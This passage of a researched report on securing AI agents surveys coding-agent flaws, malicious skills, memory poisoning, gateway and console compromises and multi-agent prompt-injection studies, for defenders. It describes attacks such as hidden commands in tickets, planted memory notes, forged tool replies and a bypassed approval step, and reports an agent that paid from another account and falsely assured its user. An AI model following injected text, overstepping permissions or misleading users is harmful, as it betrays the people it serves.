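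About half of Forever Security's customers had run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. These companies pay to have their agents monitored, so they may use agents more heavily than most, and Forever Security benefits commercially from showing that the danger is common.

### Published flaws in coding agents

The flaws researchers published this year concern many of the same files. The US National Vulnerability Database listed 15 entries for Claude Code and 10 for Cursor between January and 29 September 2026, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Programmierwerkzeuge mit eigenen Lücken* (2026). These flaws affected sandboxes, network permissions and configuration files. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten* (2026) reviews five more advisories, all published between 13 and 16 October. The table groups examples from both articles by cause.

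| Cause | Examples |
|---|---|
| The approval check examines something other than the command that runs | Mistral Vibe, Roo Code |
| The agent starts or contacts tool servers named in a stranger's project | JetBrains Junie CLI, ZCode |
| The agent loads configuration files unsafely | Claude Code, Gemini CLI |
| Code gets out of the sandbox | Cursor |

These are mostly failures of ordinary code. Roo Code, for example, could automatically approve a command that the user had forbidden, and a model that resisted every prompt injection would not fix that. An update fixes four of the five flaws from October, but Roo Code's developers have ended the project, so its remaining users will not get a fix.

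A widely used agent attracts more researchers, and a vendor that publishes every flaw it finds will have more entries than one that fixes them quietly. An abandoned program like Roo Code may get few new entries because nobody is looking for flaws in it any more. The totals therefore don't show that Claude Code is less safe than Cursor.

Searching for software flaws has also increased sharply. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that, by one count, the number of flaws published in 2026 across all software passed 100,000 on 13 November, up from about 48,000 in all of 2025. Software is very unlikely to have become twice as flawed in a year, so the rise probably comes from more searching. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck says that AI-assisted searching accounts for most of what the company is seeing. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. That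 share should have fallen if the extra searching had found only trivial flaws, so at least some of the new ones matter.

### Skill marketplaces

Estimates of how many published skills are malicious vary. ClawHub is the largest public marketplace for skills. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), the security company Koi audited 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones (12%) in a campaign it called ClawHavoc. Koi later raised the number to 824 as the marketplace grew. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco estimate that the campaign accounted for roughly 20% of the marketplace.

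A broader study of 98,380 public skills confirmed 157 (0.16%) as malicious. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) re-examined those 157 and agreed on only 95, judging the others harmless, risky without bad intent, or impossible to classify. The high percentages probably reflect one campaign that flooded a small marketplace, so they are a poor guide to the risk of an average skill today. However, they show how quickly a marketplace can fill with malicious skills when publishing costs almost nothing.

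ClawHub scans its skills automatically, but two of the five marketplaces that Yang and colleagues list, SkillsMP and skills.rest, have no scanner. They tested six scanners on human-labelled skills. The best one, skill-vetter, missed 7.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 5,000 of the 85,130 skills they collected from ClawHub. No marketplace uses skill-vetter. One scanner that ClawHub uses returns a warning against installing 45.8% of the skills it has checked.

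The scanners' mistakes suggest that they need to account for what a skill is for. They often flagged a skill for reading a password even when the skill needed it to do its job. They also missed attacks they had partly detected, because they rated the danger too low or dismissed it in a later review. Results also depended heavily on the language model behind the scanner. On one dataset, Tencent's scanner scored 0.16 with one model and 0.79 with another, where 1 is perfect.

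Flawed skills are a separate problem from malicious ones. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 for honest mistakes that would let outside text run as code. Automated tools flagged suspicious cases, and the researchers reviewed 3,428 of them by hand. They confirmed such a flaw in the code of 315 skills, or 0.6% of the marketplace. They tested 22 of the flaws in an isolated environment and exploited 21.

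The figure of 315 is probably an undercount, because the study covered only two kinds of flaw and two programming languages. The figure also depends partly on judgement, since the two reviewers agreed less often about these flaws than about the other problems they examined.

In the same study, 49.6% of the skills whose outside code libraries the researchers could identify relied on a version with a published flaw. In most of them, the flaw was already public when the author released the skill. But an attacker's text could reach the flawed part of the library in only 3.0% of the affected skills. A marketplace that sorted its warnings by the number of outdated libraries would spend most of its effort on flaws that an agent can't trigger.

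The researchers then gave a working agent 200 of the suspicious skills, along with outside content containing hidden commands. The agent ran the attacker's command in 48.5% of cases, but the command reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 5.0%. Usually the agent had already run the command by accident while starting the skill.

Suppose the support agent has a skill for tracking parcels that copies the tracking number from a ticket into a command for the shell, the computer's command interpreter. A stranger can write a "tracking number" that the shell treats as a command and runs before the skill starts. Li and colleagues recommend that harnesses pass such values directly to the program without a shell. This change would protect every skill, including those no longer maintained.

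These percentages don't measure how many users are at risk, because a few skills account for many installations. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) therefore chose its 6,309 skills from the middle of the popularity range. It excluded the most popular skills because they already get scrutiny, and unused ones because they put no users at risk.

### Memory that outlasts the session

Memory poisoning means getting an agent to save false or hostile information that will influence it later. In Chu's example, a support agent saved a false refund rule from an attachment and approved a fraudulent refund six weeks later. By then, the rule would have looked like company knowledge.

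*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander et al., 2026) tested the later stage of such an attack by placing hostile instructions in agents' memory and instruction files and checking whether the agents acted on them in later sessions. The planted instructions succeeded where the same kind of attack from outside content failed. One likely reason is that agents treat their own notes as more trustworthy than a web page. The experiment began with the instructions already in place, so it doesn't show how hard they are to plant.

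*IssueTrojanBench* (2026) tests attacks that put hostile text in an issue a coding agent has been asked to fix. Some attacks tried to get the agent to weaken its own instruction files or save hidden scripts that would run again later. The benchmark made 4,176 runs on six combinations of agent (Codex, Cursor and Claude Code) and model (GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). Its headline success rate was 79%, but that rate doesn't show how often agents made lasting changes, because it also counts attacks that only got the agent to install a harmful package. Newer models may resist better.

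Even a planted note that rarely works can be dangerous, because the agent may load it many times. If the agent followed the note in 5% of sessions, independently each time, it would have a 64% chance of following it at least once in 20 sessions. The attacker only has to plant the note once, while an attacker who uses hostile tickets has to send a new one for each attempt.

### Asking before trusting a folder

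Many coding agents ask the user whether to trust a folder before they load its files. This lets the user back out of opening a stranger's project, but it has two weaknesses. First, the files can change after the user approves the folder. *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* (Antunovic) describes a February 2026 report that one approval covers every future session in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Anthropic and OpenAI classed the report as informational, Google marked it "Won't Fix", and all three closed it without a change. Second, the user may have no reason to refuse, since most people would trust a folder such as their own Downloads.

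A harness could request approval again whenever an instruction or settings file changes. That would catch a file planted after the first approval, but it would also produce more prompts, and people stop reading prompts that are almost always harmless. Suppose a developer sees 60 prompts each working day and spends 20 seconds reading each one, for a total of 20 minutes. If one in 10,000 is malicious, the developer will see one about every eight months. Clicking "yes" without reading saves time every day and almost never causes visible harm.

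Approval fatigue is a good reason not to ask developers to approve every action, but a weaker reason not to ask about rare and serious changes. Developers seldom add a tool server or redirect the model's requests to another address, so a prompt for either would stand out. The prompt would have to show exactly what will change, because a planted file can describe the change as routine setup.

Approval prompts also give no protection when nobody is there to answer them. Backslash Security found that Codex's mode for unattended work follows AGENTS.md without asking for approval before each command. Automated jobs need limits that don't depend on a person.

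### Signing, locking and labelling

A signature on a skill or an extension proves who published it and that nobody has altered it since. *The Downloads Folder as an Agent Kill Chain* (Trent, 2026) reports that Cursor's marketplace served a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026, and that up to 5,000 users installed it. Anthropic had not made that copy, so a check for its signature could have rejected it, unless the attacker had also stolen the signing key. But a signature can't protect users from the publisher. The developer of postmark-mcp, for example, added a line of code that copied customers' e-mail.

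Pinning means staying on one version until somebody approves another. Users who had pinned the extension before 29 October would not have received the tampered copy. Pinning also keeps old flaws in place, and since many skills on ClawHub included outdated libraries when first published, a pinned skill may never have had a safe version. Pinning works best when someone is responsible for reviewing updates.

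Write-protected settings address the Forever Security attacks more directly. If an administrator's account owns the settings file and the agent runs under the developer's account, the agent can read the file but not add a tool server to it. The protection has to come from the operating system or from rules that no project can override, because Codex could start a copy of itself with its safeguards off. Protecting only the machine-wide file would not have stopped the Claude Code variant, which changed settings inside the project. The harness would also need to ignore any project setting that redirects the model's requests.

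Locked settings don't prevent harm in the current session. An agent that follows a planted file could still install the malicious package directly, and only a sandbox or a block on that package would stop it. Developers also can no longer ask the agent to set up a new tool server, but this seems a minor inconvenience because most of them add one only a few times a year.

The harness can record where each memory note came from and apply different rules to different sources. The false refund rule would carry the label "outside document", and the code that approves refunds would ignore any note with that label. If the harness only showed the label to the model, the model could still act on the note. The label also has to stay attached when the agent rewrites its notes. When the agent combines five notes into a summary, the summary should keep the label of the least trusted one. Otherwise, an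 attacker's claim will be stored as the agent's own conclusion.

This rule has a drawback, because almost all of a support agent's information about its customers comes from their tickets. The agent could still use notes with the lowest label to write better replies, for example by recalling that a customer prefers to be phoned, as long as those notes can't authorise a payment. An expiry date would limit the damage further. Deleting low-trust notes after 30 days would have prevented the payment in Chu's example, but it would also have deleted the customer's preference.

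## The consoles, gateways and agents that direct other agents

Locking one developer's settings file protects only that developer's computer, but a company with many agents usually manages them through shared systems. Anyone who controls one of these systems can influence every agent that depends on it.

### The layer above the agent

Suppose the support company now has three agents: the support agent, a billing agent that pays refunds and a reporting agent that writes monthly summaries. Staff create and configure all three in the web console. A workflow platform starts the right agent in response to events such as a new ticket. A lead agent splits larger jobs into tasks and hands them to the other agents.

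The agents reach their models through a gateway, a server between the company and its model providers. The gateway adds the provider's API key to each request, so the agents don't need provider keys of their own. It also chooses a model, records the cost and passes back the reply.

| Part | What it holds | What an attacker in control of it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Console | Every agent's instructions, connections and approval rules | Let all three agents send mail without approval |
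| Gateway | Provider keys, and all text going to and from the models | Read customer records, or replace a model's reply |
| Workflow platform | Triggers, and credentials for connected systems | Start the billing agent with invented input |
| Lead agent | The right to assign tasks | Tell the billing agent to pay a refund nobody requested |

An attacker who gets into the console can change the agents' rules directly, instead of trying, perhaps many times, to mislead a model with a hostile ticket. The agents will then do harm while following their instructions correctly.

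An attacker in the gateway doesn't have to mislead a model either. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a chain of flaws in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, that let an ordinary user become an administrator and run code on the server. In a demonstration, the compromised gateway then sent false tool calls to agents such as Claude Code. A model's resistance to prompt injection can't stop this, because the false call doesn't come from the model. But the harness's checks still apply. If the support agent's harness allows mail only to the customer who wrote the ticket, it will refuse a false call that names another address.

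### ServiceNow: an e-mail address as proof of identity

ServiceNow sells a platform that companies use to run internal processes, such as ordering hardware or requesting IT support. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni reported a flaw that let someone without an account impersonate any ServiceNow user and run AI agents in that user's name. ServiceNow rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*.

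Employees can talk to ServiceNow's chatbot from outside programs such as Slack. The program identifies itself with a secret, and ServiceNow matches the sender to a ServiceNow account. When ServiceNow added connections of this kind for AI agents, it gave every customer the same secret, which never changed. It also matched senders to accounts by e-mail address alone, without a second factor. Anyone who knew the secret could therefore message the chatbot of any customer with these connections, posing as any employee whose e-mail address they knew.

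AppOmni considers the risk from these two mistakes alone fairly small. An attacker could send a misleading message to support staff in an administrator's name, but the replies went to a preset address whose messages the attacker couldn't read.

The agents made the flaw much more serious. Costello found an internal workflow that could start any active agent the impersonated user was allowed to run, even if the customer had not made that agent available in any chat channel. ServiceNow had also supplied an example agent that could create records in any table. Posing as an administrator, Costello had this agent create a new user and give it administrator rights. Costello then reset the new user's password and logged in.

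The agent asked for confirmation before each change. Costello could not see these questions, but waited 8 to 10 seconds and sent a second message telling the agent to proceed. The approval step failed because the agent accepted the answer through the same channel as the false request. The support company would have the same problem if an employee could approve a refund by replying in the chat where the request arrived. Requiring approval in a separate program with its own login would have stopped this version of the attack.

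On 30 October, a week after AppOmni's report, ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts by replacing the secret and removing the example agent. When the flaw became public in January, The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. But Costello told TechInformed that conversation logs don't show whether someone impersonated the user. An investigator would have to look for other signs, such as an administrator's request from an unusual internet address, so some attacks could have gone unnoticed.

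### Lilli: instructions stored beside the data

The consulting firm McKinsey runs an internal AI platform, Lilli, for its more than 43,000 employees. On 28 February 2026, the security company CodeWall directed its own attack agent at Lilli without giving the agent any credentials. CodeWall reports in *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* that the agent gained full read and write access to the production database within two hours.

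The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which Lilli's software accepts requests. Twenty-two did not require a login, and one of these wrote employees' searches to the database. It handled the search text safely but copied the names of the data fields directly into the database command, so a caller could hide commands in a field name. The agent worked out the structure of the database command from error messages over 15 attempts.

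CodeWall says the database held 46.5 million chat messages and the standing instructions that governed how Lilli answered and what it refused. CodeWall also says an attacker could have rewritten those instructions with one database command, for example to distort financial advice or remove safety rules. It does not say that it changed any of them.

Its claim that a changed instruction "leaves no log trail" is too strong in general. A database can log every change, but this helps only if the company has turned logging on and somebody reviews the logs.

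McKinsey (2026) confirmed a vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data. CodeWall's large totals don't necessarily contradict that finding, because an attacker can count records without opening them. McKinsey's statement does not mention the stored instructions.

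Outsiders can't confirm how much control CodeWall had. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, notes that the exact payloads remain unpublished. He describes the case as a failure of ordinary application security that reached an AI system. That seems right about how the agent got in, but the possible harm was different, because in most business software, write access to a table of text would not let an attacker change how the program behaves.

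### LiteLLM: two malicious releases in one year

The third case was a real attack. In March 2026, the criminal group TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its automated build process. Tetrate's *Is LiteLLM Safe to Use?* (2026) explains that the group used this access to get a maintainer's credentials for PyPI, the public library from which developers install Python software. On 24 March, the group published two versions of LiteLLM containing malware.

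The malware ran whenever Python started, even if no program on the computer was using LiteLLM. It collected cloud keys, login keys and environment variables, and installed a back door. GitLab's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) advised anyone who had run either version to assume that every credential available to LiteLLM had leaked. On a gateway, those credentials can include the company's keys for all its model providers.

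Estimates of the attack's scale are hard to reconcile. LiteLLM says the malicious packages were available for about 40 minutes, while Tetrate says roughly three hours. At LiteLLM's average of 3.4 million downloads a day, there would have been about 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes or 425,000 in three hours. Many of those would have been older versions. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says the attack affected 434,000 software pipelines. That figure may include pipelines that used LiteLLM but never installed a malicious version.

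LiteLLM responded with a new release process, which its *Security Update* says had isolated environments and stronger security gates. On 21 October, attackers used that process to publish another malicious version, 1.107.0.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to a master key that someone had placed in a public code repository in May. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that nobody had revoked the key, which the attackers used to steal GitHub tokens from three LiteLLM engineers. They used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious release and to approve it, according to *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026). Requiring a second engineer to approve each release offers little protection against an attacker who can act as both engineers.

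LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline built, signed and published the October version. A customer who checked the signature would have found it genuine, as SolarWinds' customers did in 2020. Staying on an earlier version would have protected LiteLLM's customers. The malware also read provider keys from the gateway's database, according to Tetrate, which sells a competing gateway.

| Case | Missing check | Reach | Exploited or demonstrated |
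|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | A shared secret and an e-mail address replaced a login | Any active agent the impersonated user could run | Demonstrated, with no known attack |
| Lilli | No login on 22 endpoints, and unchecked field names | Chats and standing instructions across the platform | Access demonstrated, with no reported change to instructions |
| LiteLLM, March | A compromised scanner gave access to release credentials | Credentials on computers that installed either version | Exploited |
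| LiteLLM, October | Nobody revoked a published master key | Credentials on computers that ran version 1.107.0 | Exploited |

### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose an employee tells the lead agent to sort out a customer's problem. The lead agent has the support agent read the ticket. The support agent reports that the customer is owed $900, and the lead agent instructs the billing agent to pay it.

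The billing agent may be able to verify only that the instruction came from a genuine lead agent. It can't determine which employee made the request, whether that employee may approve $900, or that the amount came from a stranger's ticket. If the employee's limit is $100 and the billing agent's is $5,000, the handoff raises the employee's effective limit to $5,000. It also gives the ticket's author some influence over the billing agent, which never reads tickets.

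Costello found a similar problem in earlier research on ServiceNow, which lets agents discover one another and work together. AppOmni says an attacker could trick an agent into recruiting more powerful agents for a malicious task. In *BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420)*, Costello links this to second-order prompt injection, in which hostile text reaches one agent and takes effect through another.

The earlier rule for a single agent was that an action must fall within what the user may do (U), what the agent may do (A) and what the task requires (T). For the refund, the natural extension is

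permitted = U ∩ T ∩ A(billing)

A stricter version would also require the lead agent to have permission to pay refunds, but the lead agent would then need every permission that any agent beneath it uses, which would make it the most valuable agent to attack. It is probably better to let the lead agent request refunds but not pay them, and to have the payment system check the employee's limit.

The payment system can do this only if the employee's identity reaches it in a form that the agents can't alter. OAuth Token Exchange, a 2020 standard, supports tokens that name both the user and the agent and can also list programs that acted earlier in the chain. But under the standard, services must not use those earlier entries to decide whether to allow access, so the entries help an investigator reconstruct what happened but don't stop authority from widening.

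Transaction Tokens, a design from the Internet Engineering Task Force, would carry more information, including the user's identity and the purpose and details of the original request. Each short-lived signed token would pass through a series of services inside one organisation. For the refund, the token could specify the employee, the order and a $100 limit, and the payment system would refuse a $900 refund. Agents at different companies would also need to agree on whose signatures to accept.

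Neither token shows whether hostile text influenced the request. Every identity check would pass even if the ticket falsely claimed that the customer was owed $90. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a record that links source data to the final action, with an entry for each handoff between agents. An investigator could use this record to trace the $90 to the ticket. The payment system could also use it to refuse amounts that came only from a customer's text.

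### An experiment with hostile text and several agents

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested how hostile content moves through such systems. The researchers used several published frameworks in which a coordinating agent assigns work to agents that read web pages or files and agents that run code. They controlled only the content an agent would read.

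With GPT-4o as the model, hostile web pages caused the system to run the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the coordinator. Some other combinations of model and coordinator ran the code every time. The attacks also worked when the individual agents resisted prompt injection or refused harmful actions in separate tests.

An attack can pass through several agents without any of them doing anything obviously wrong. One agent reports what it read, the coordinator trusts the report because it came from within the system, and another agent carries out the coordinator's instructions. A company that tests its support and billing agents separately may therefore miss an attack that works on the two together.

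GPT-4o dates from 2024, and recent models resist injected text much better, so the percentages are a poor estimate of today's risk. The experiment also followed attacks through one system and did not measure how far they would spread across a company.

Dehghantanha lists weak authentication and an open message channel as typical conditions for attacks between agents. Better authentication would stop an outsider from posing as the lead agent, but it would not have stopped these attacks, in which genuine agents passed on the hostile content.

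### Is this layer less mature than the rest?

Companies appear to have deployed these systems faster than they have secured them. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reports that nearly one in ten public LiteLLM gateways still accepted the default key when the security company Wiz examined them. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* describes a missing permission check that let a read-only user change the gateway's settings.

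LiteLLM took at least five months to fix that flaw. Check Point reported it in October 2025, according to Tetrate, and the earliest version that LiteLLM describes as fixed came out on 30 March 2026. Not every vendor in this layer was as slow, since ServiceNow fixed its hosted systems in a week.

Separation between customers has also failed, most clearly with ServiceNow's shared secret, where one leaked value worked across its customers. A milder case involved n8n-MCP, a tool server that helps AI assistants build automated workflows. CERT.hr (2026) records that one customer of a shared installation could read or delete saved workflow versions left over from an earlier single-customer installation. The flaw has a severity score of 4.2, and n8n-MCP's developers have fixed it.

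Logs have caused problems by recording too little or too much. ServiceNow's conversation logs didn't reveal impersonation. LiteLLM's logs could include users' API keys in plain text if a company had added a certain kind of custom safety filter. LiteLLM says these keys could reach administrators' spending records and outside monitoring systems. A company that sent its logs to more places to improve oversight would have exposed the keys to more people.

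Attackers already target these systems. The US government's catalogue of exploited flaws has a June 2026 entry for LiteLLM, in addition to the September entry for its login check. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports that Wiz's decoy servers recorded attacks on LiteLLM, cryptocurrency mining and attempts to steal credentials from running AI systems.

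This evidence suggests that consoles and gateways are less mature than established login systems, which usually don't ship with one password for every customer. It doesn't show that they are less mature than tool servers or skills, many of which also lack basic checks, because nobody has applied the same tests to each layer. Much of the evidence also concerns LiteLLM, whose popularity and public code attract researchers.

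The stronger reason for concern is that one flaw in these systems can affect many agents. A missing permission check in a tool server exposes whatever that server can access, but the same mistake in a gateway can expose the text and keys of every agent that uses it.

### The case for a central gateway

A shared gateway also gives the company one place to enforce rules. The company can replace a leaked provider key once, instead of finding every copy held by individual agents. It can also block an agent or compare the requests of all its agents in one log. LiteLLM says a single control plane can keep each caller's identity, permissions and spending separate even when several departments share an agent. This is a vendor's description of its own product, but such a record would fill some of the gap that handoffs create.

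Consoles can also help companies find neglected agents. ServiceNow's console can require approval before anyone deploys an agent, and it can list active agents that nobody has used for more than 90 days. The list matters because Costello's attack could start agents that a customer had never made available. The support company could use such a list to find agents its pilot team left running.

Centralising control can make a company less likely to lose any agents to an attacker, but more likely to lose all of them. Suppose the company has 20 agents with separately managed settings, and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of taking over each one. The chance of losing at least one is 64%, and the expected number lost is one. If a single console controls all 20 and the attacker has a 5% chance of taking it over, the expected number lost is still one, but the company has a 95% chance of losing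 none and a 5% chance of losing all of them.

The single console is much safer if any one agent can read the whole customer database, because losing one agent would then be almost as bad as losing 20. It is a worse choice if each agent can reach only a small part of the company's data and the company could survive losing one part but not all of them. The 5% is also unlikely to be the same in both cases. The company can protect one console better than 20 sets of settings, but an attacker will also spend more on an attack that gains 20 agents at once.

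Strict central control can also lead staff to use unapproved AI tools. Eric Woodruff, chief identity architect at the security company Semperis, told TechInformed that companies need enforceable AI rules but risk creating "shadow AI" if they stifle AI use. An employee who finds the approved console too slow, for example, may use a personal agent outside it.

The support company may also have more copies of the gateway than it thinks. Tetrate points out that copies can run on developers' laptops, in build systems and in production, and that other products may include LiteLLM without the customer realising it. Even if the company updates the gateway it knows about, a forgotten copy on a laptop can still hold the same provider keys and run a version with published flaws.

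## Finding the weakest control and reducing what it exposes

A search for the weakest control starts with a list of what is deployed, because the support company can't update a copy of its gateway that everyone has forgotten.

1. List every agent, identity, tool server and settings file, and name an owner for each.
2. For each asset an attacker might want, draw the routes that lead to it.
3. Estimate what each step would cost the attacker, add up the steps along each route, and find the cheapest route.
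4. Fix that route, or reduce what an attacker gains by taking it.
5. Recalculate, and start again whenever the system changes.

### Listing what exists

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, starts its checklist with an inventory of agents. For every agent, including those in pilot projects, the company should record an accountable owner, a business purpose, the systems and data the agent can reach, and the actions it can take. The entries should come from the agent's actual permissions, because a project description such as "answers tickets" won't reveal a token that grants too much access to email.

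| Item | Detail that is easy to leave out | Where forgotten ones may turn up |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Who is responsible now, if the builder has left | Model providers' bills, the gateway's log |
| Identities | Full scope, expiry date and last use | The login system's list of OAuth grants, the cloud provider's list of service accounts |
| Tool servers | Settings as well as version | Agents' settings files, a scan of the company's own network |
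| Settings and instruction files | Who can change them | Code repositories, developers' laptops |
| Consoles and gateways | Copies inside other products | Lists of software components, network logs |

Such a list soon goes out of date. TechInformed cites a forecast by the research company Gartner that up to 40% of business applications will include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. Some will arrive in updates to products a company already uses.

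The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from five countries, recommends that a company keep a trusted registry of its agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't listed. Refusing access helps the company find unlisted agents that might otherwise run unnoticed for years, because they stop working and their users complain.

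### Drawing the routes

Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, described a way to draw an attacker's options. The goal goes at the top, and the ways of reaching it branch out below. Some branches are alternatives, and others are steps that the attacker must complete together. If each step has a cost, the cost of the goal follows from two rules:

cost of alternatives = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

cost of steps needed together = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

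Dehghantanha's privilege-escalation distance normally counts every step as one, but an attack tree can assign an approval step a high difficulty if the employee reads each message and a difficulty near zero if not.

People often worry most about a part of a system that an attacker would not choose to attack. In one of Schneier's examples, users of PGP, an e-mail encryption program, worried about whether their keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long. The attack tree shows that key length hardly matters, because an attacker can record the user's keystrokes or alter the program on the user's computer far more easily than break either key.

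A simple tree can misjudge the effort an attack takes when routes share a step. Suppose the pilot team's tool server also stores the mail token. An attacker who takes over the server gets the token with no extra effort, but a tree that lists the two thefts separately will count effort for both. Researchers have developed many variants to handle such complications. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) traces these trees to "threat logic trees" from 1991 and counts more than 30 approaches, some of which add defences, timing or the order of actions. A small company can probably manage with the basic tree and a note beside each shared step.

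### The support agent with invented costs

Suppose an attacker would gain $10,000 by copying the support company's customer records. The costs below are invented and include the attacker's time and risk as well as money.

| Route | What the attacker has to do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tool server | Exploit a flaw in the pilot team's server | $4,000 |
| Planted text | Write tickets that mislead the model ($3,000) and get the data out through an outward channel ($2,000) | $5,000 |
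| Stolen token | Obtain a token that opens the database | $6,000 |
| Console | Take over the administrator's console | $7,000 |
| The model itself | Break the model directly, for example by tampering with its training | $12,000 |

The cheapest route, through the tool server, costs $4,000 and leaves the attacker a profit of $6,000. If the company spends its whole security budget on the last route and raises the cost of breaking the model from $12,000 to $30,000, the attacker's profit stays the same. That route was already unprofitable, and attacking the tool server still costs $4,000.

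Buying a model that better resists planted text would help by raising the $3,000 in the second row, but the attacker would still prefer the tool server.

To deter this attacker with stronger controls alone, the company has to fix four routes. In the next table, each fix raises the cost of one route to $11,000.

| Routes fixed | Cheapest remaining route | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Tool server, $4,000 | $6,000 |
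| Tool server | Planted text, $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Tool server, planted text | Stolen token, $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Tool server, planted text, token | Console, $7,000 | $3,000 |
| Tool server, planted text, token, console | None below $11,000 | None |

The first three fixes halve the attacker's profit, but the attack is still worth making. They would deter an attacker who expected to gain less, but the company isn't protected from this one until it makes the fourth fix.

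The company could instead reduce what the attacker gains. Suppose the database releases only a few fields of each record, and only for customers with an open ticket. If that lowers the gain to $4,500, attacks through planted text, a stolen token or the console would all cost more than they return. An attack on the tool server would still make a $500 profit, but even a modest repair would eliminate it, so the company would need two changes instead of four.

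This result holds only if the database itself enforces the limit, under an administrator account that the console can't use. If the limit is a setting in the console, an attacker who takes over the console can remove it and collect the full $10,000 for $7,000. The limit will also make the agent fail on the occasional ticket that needs an older record.

The attacker's gain also differs from the company's loss. Leaking records that sell for $4,500 could cost the company far more in fines and lost customers. An attacker who wants to embarrass the company may not care what the records sell for.

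Comparing attacks by cost alone can identify the wrong route if their chances of success differ. An attacker who pays whether or not the attack works should attack only if the chance of success times the gain exceeds the cost. If the gain is $10,000, a tool-server exploit that costs $4,000 and works 30% of the time returns $3,000 on average. Planted text that costs $5,000 and works 80% of the time returns $8,000 on average, so it is the better attack despite its higher cost. Schneier suggests recording several values for each step, including skill, legality and the need for special equipment, because attackers differ in their abilities and the risks they will take.

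### Damage potential against effort

Manadhata and Wing proposed a way to measure a system's attack surface without drawing routes. They begin with the points where data enters or leaves the system and identify the resources an attacker could use there. These fall into three groups: methods, which are functions a caller can run; channels, such as network connections; and data, such as files. Each resource contributes

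damage potential ÷ effort

and the measure is the total for each group. A function that runs with full administrator rights has a high damage potential. Requiring a login before anyone can call it raises the effort.

Suppose the support company scores the damage potential of a console function at 6. If the function requires an administrator's login, which scores 3 for effort, it contributes 2. If a developer removes the login and the effort falls to 1, it contributes 6. The measure works best for comparing two versions of the same software, as in this example. A company can use it to see that an update has increased its exposure before anyone finds a flaw.

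However, the measure has a serious limitation as a guide to the weakest link, because it adds up contributions whereas an attacker needs only one entry point. The company could reduce the total by 4 either by removing eight obscure functions worth 0.5 each or by restoring the login, but only restoring the login closes the most dangerous entry point. The measure also ignores whether a function contains a flaw.

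Heumann, Keller and Türpe (2010) describe the definition as generic, though perhaps a slightly better fit for computers that offer network services. It fits agents less well. A public contact form has very few privileges, so it would score low on damage, but its text goes to an agent that can open customer records and send mail. Scoring the form properly would mean including everything the agent can do after reading that text, which amounts to drawing the route from the form to those actions.

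### One set of agents attacked in five places

Most experiments test one kind of attack, so their results don't show which part of an agent is weakest. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in five places on the same seven agents. The agents, built on models such as GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, handled simulated food deliveries, local services and travel bookings. There were 750 tasks, 50 for each place of attack in each of the three settings. Every attack tried to make the agent break a specific rule, for example by paying from somebody else's account. GPT-4.1 judged the results, and two people checked each judgement and corrected fewer than 5%.

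The table gives the results for food delivery, averaged over the seven agents.

| Where the attack enters | What the attacker must already control | Average success | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | What the user asks for | 20% | 4–42% |
| Environment | A listing or description the agent will read | 11% | 4–16% |
| Memory | The agent's stored history | 56% | 22–74% |
| Tool's reply | The output of a tool the agent trusts | 74% | 44–100% |
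| Standing instructions | The agent's system prompt | 69% | 44–86% |

Forged tool replies worked almost seven times as often as hostile text in shop listings. In one case, the attacker used a false error message to tell the agent that the user's account was frozen and that a small payment for another order would unlock it. The agent paid and assured the user that the order was a special verification order.

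These success rates leave out the cost of gaining access, so the place with the lowest rate can be the cheapest to attack. Anyone who runs a shop can write a listing. If attempts are independent and 11% succeed, an attacker needs about nine on average, which would cost about $180 at $20 each. A forged tool reply usually works on the first or second attempt, but the attacker must first take over a tool, which costs $4,000 in the invented example.

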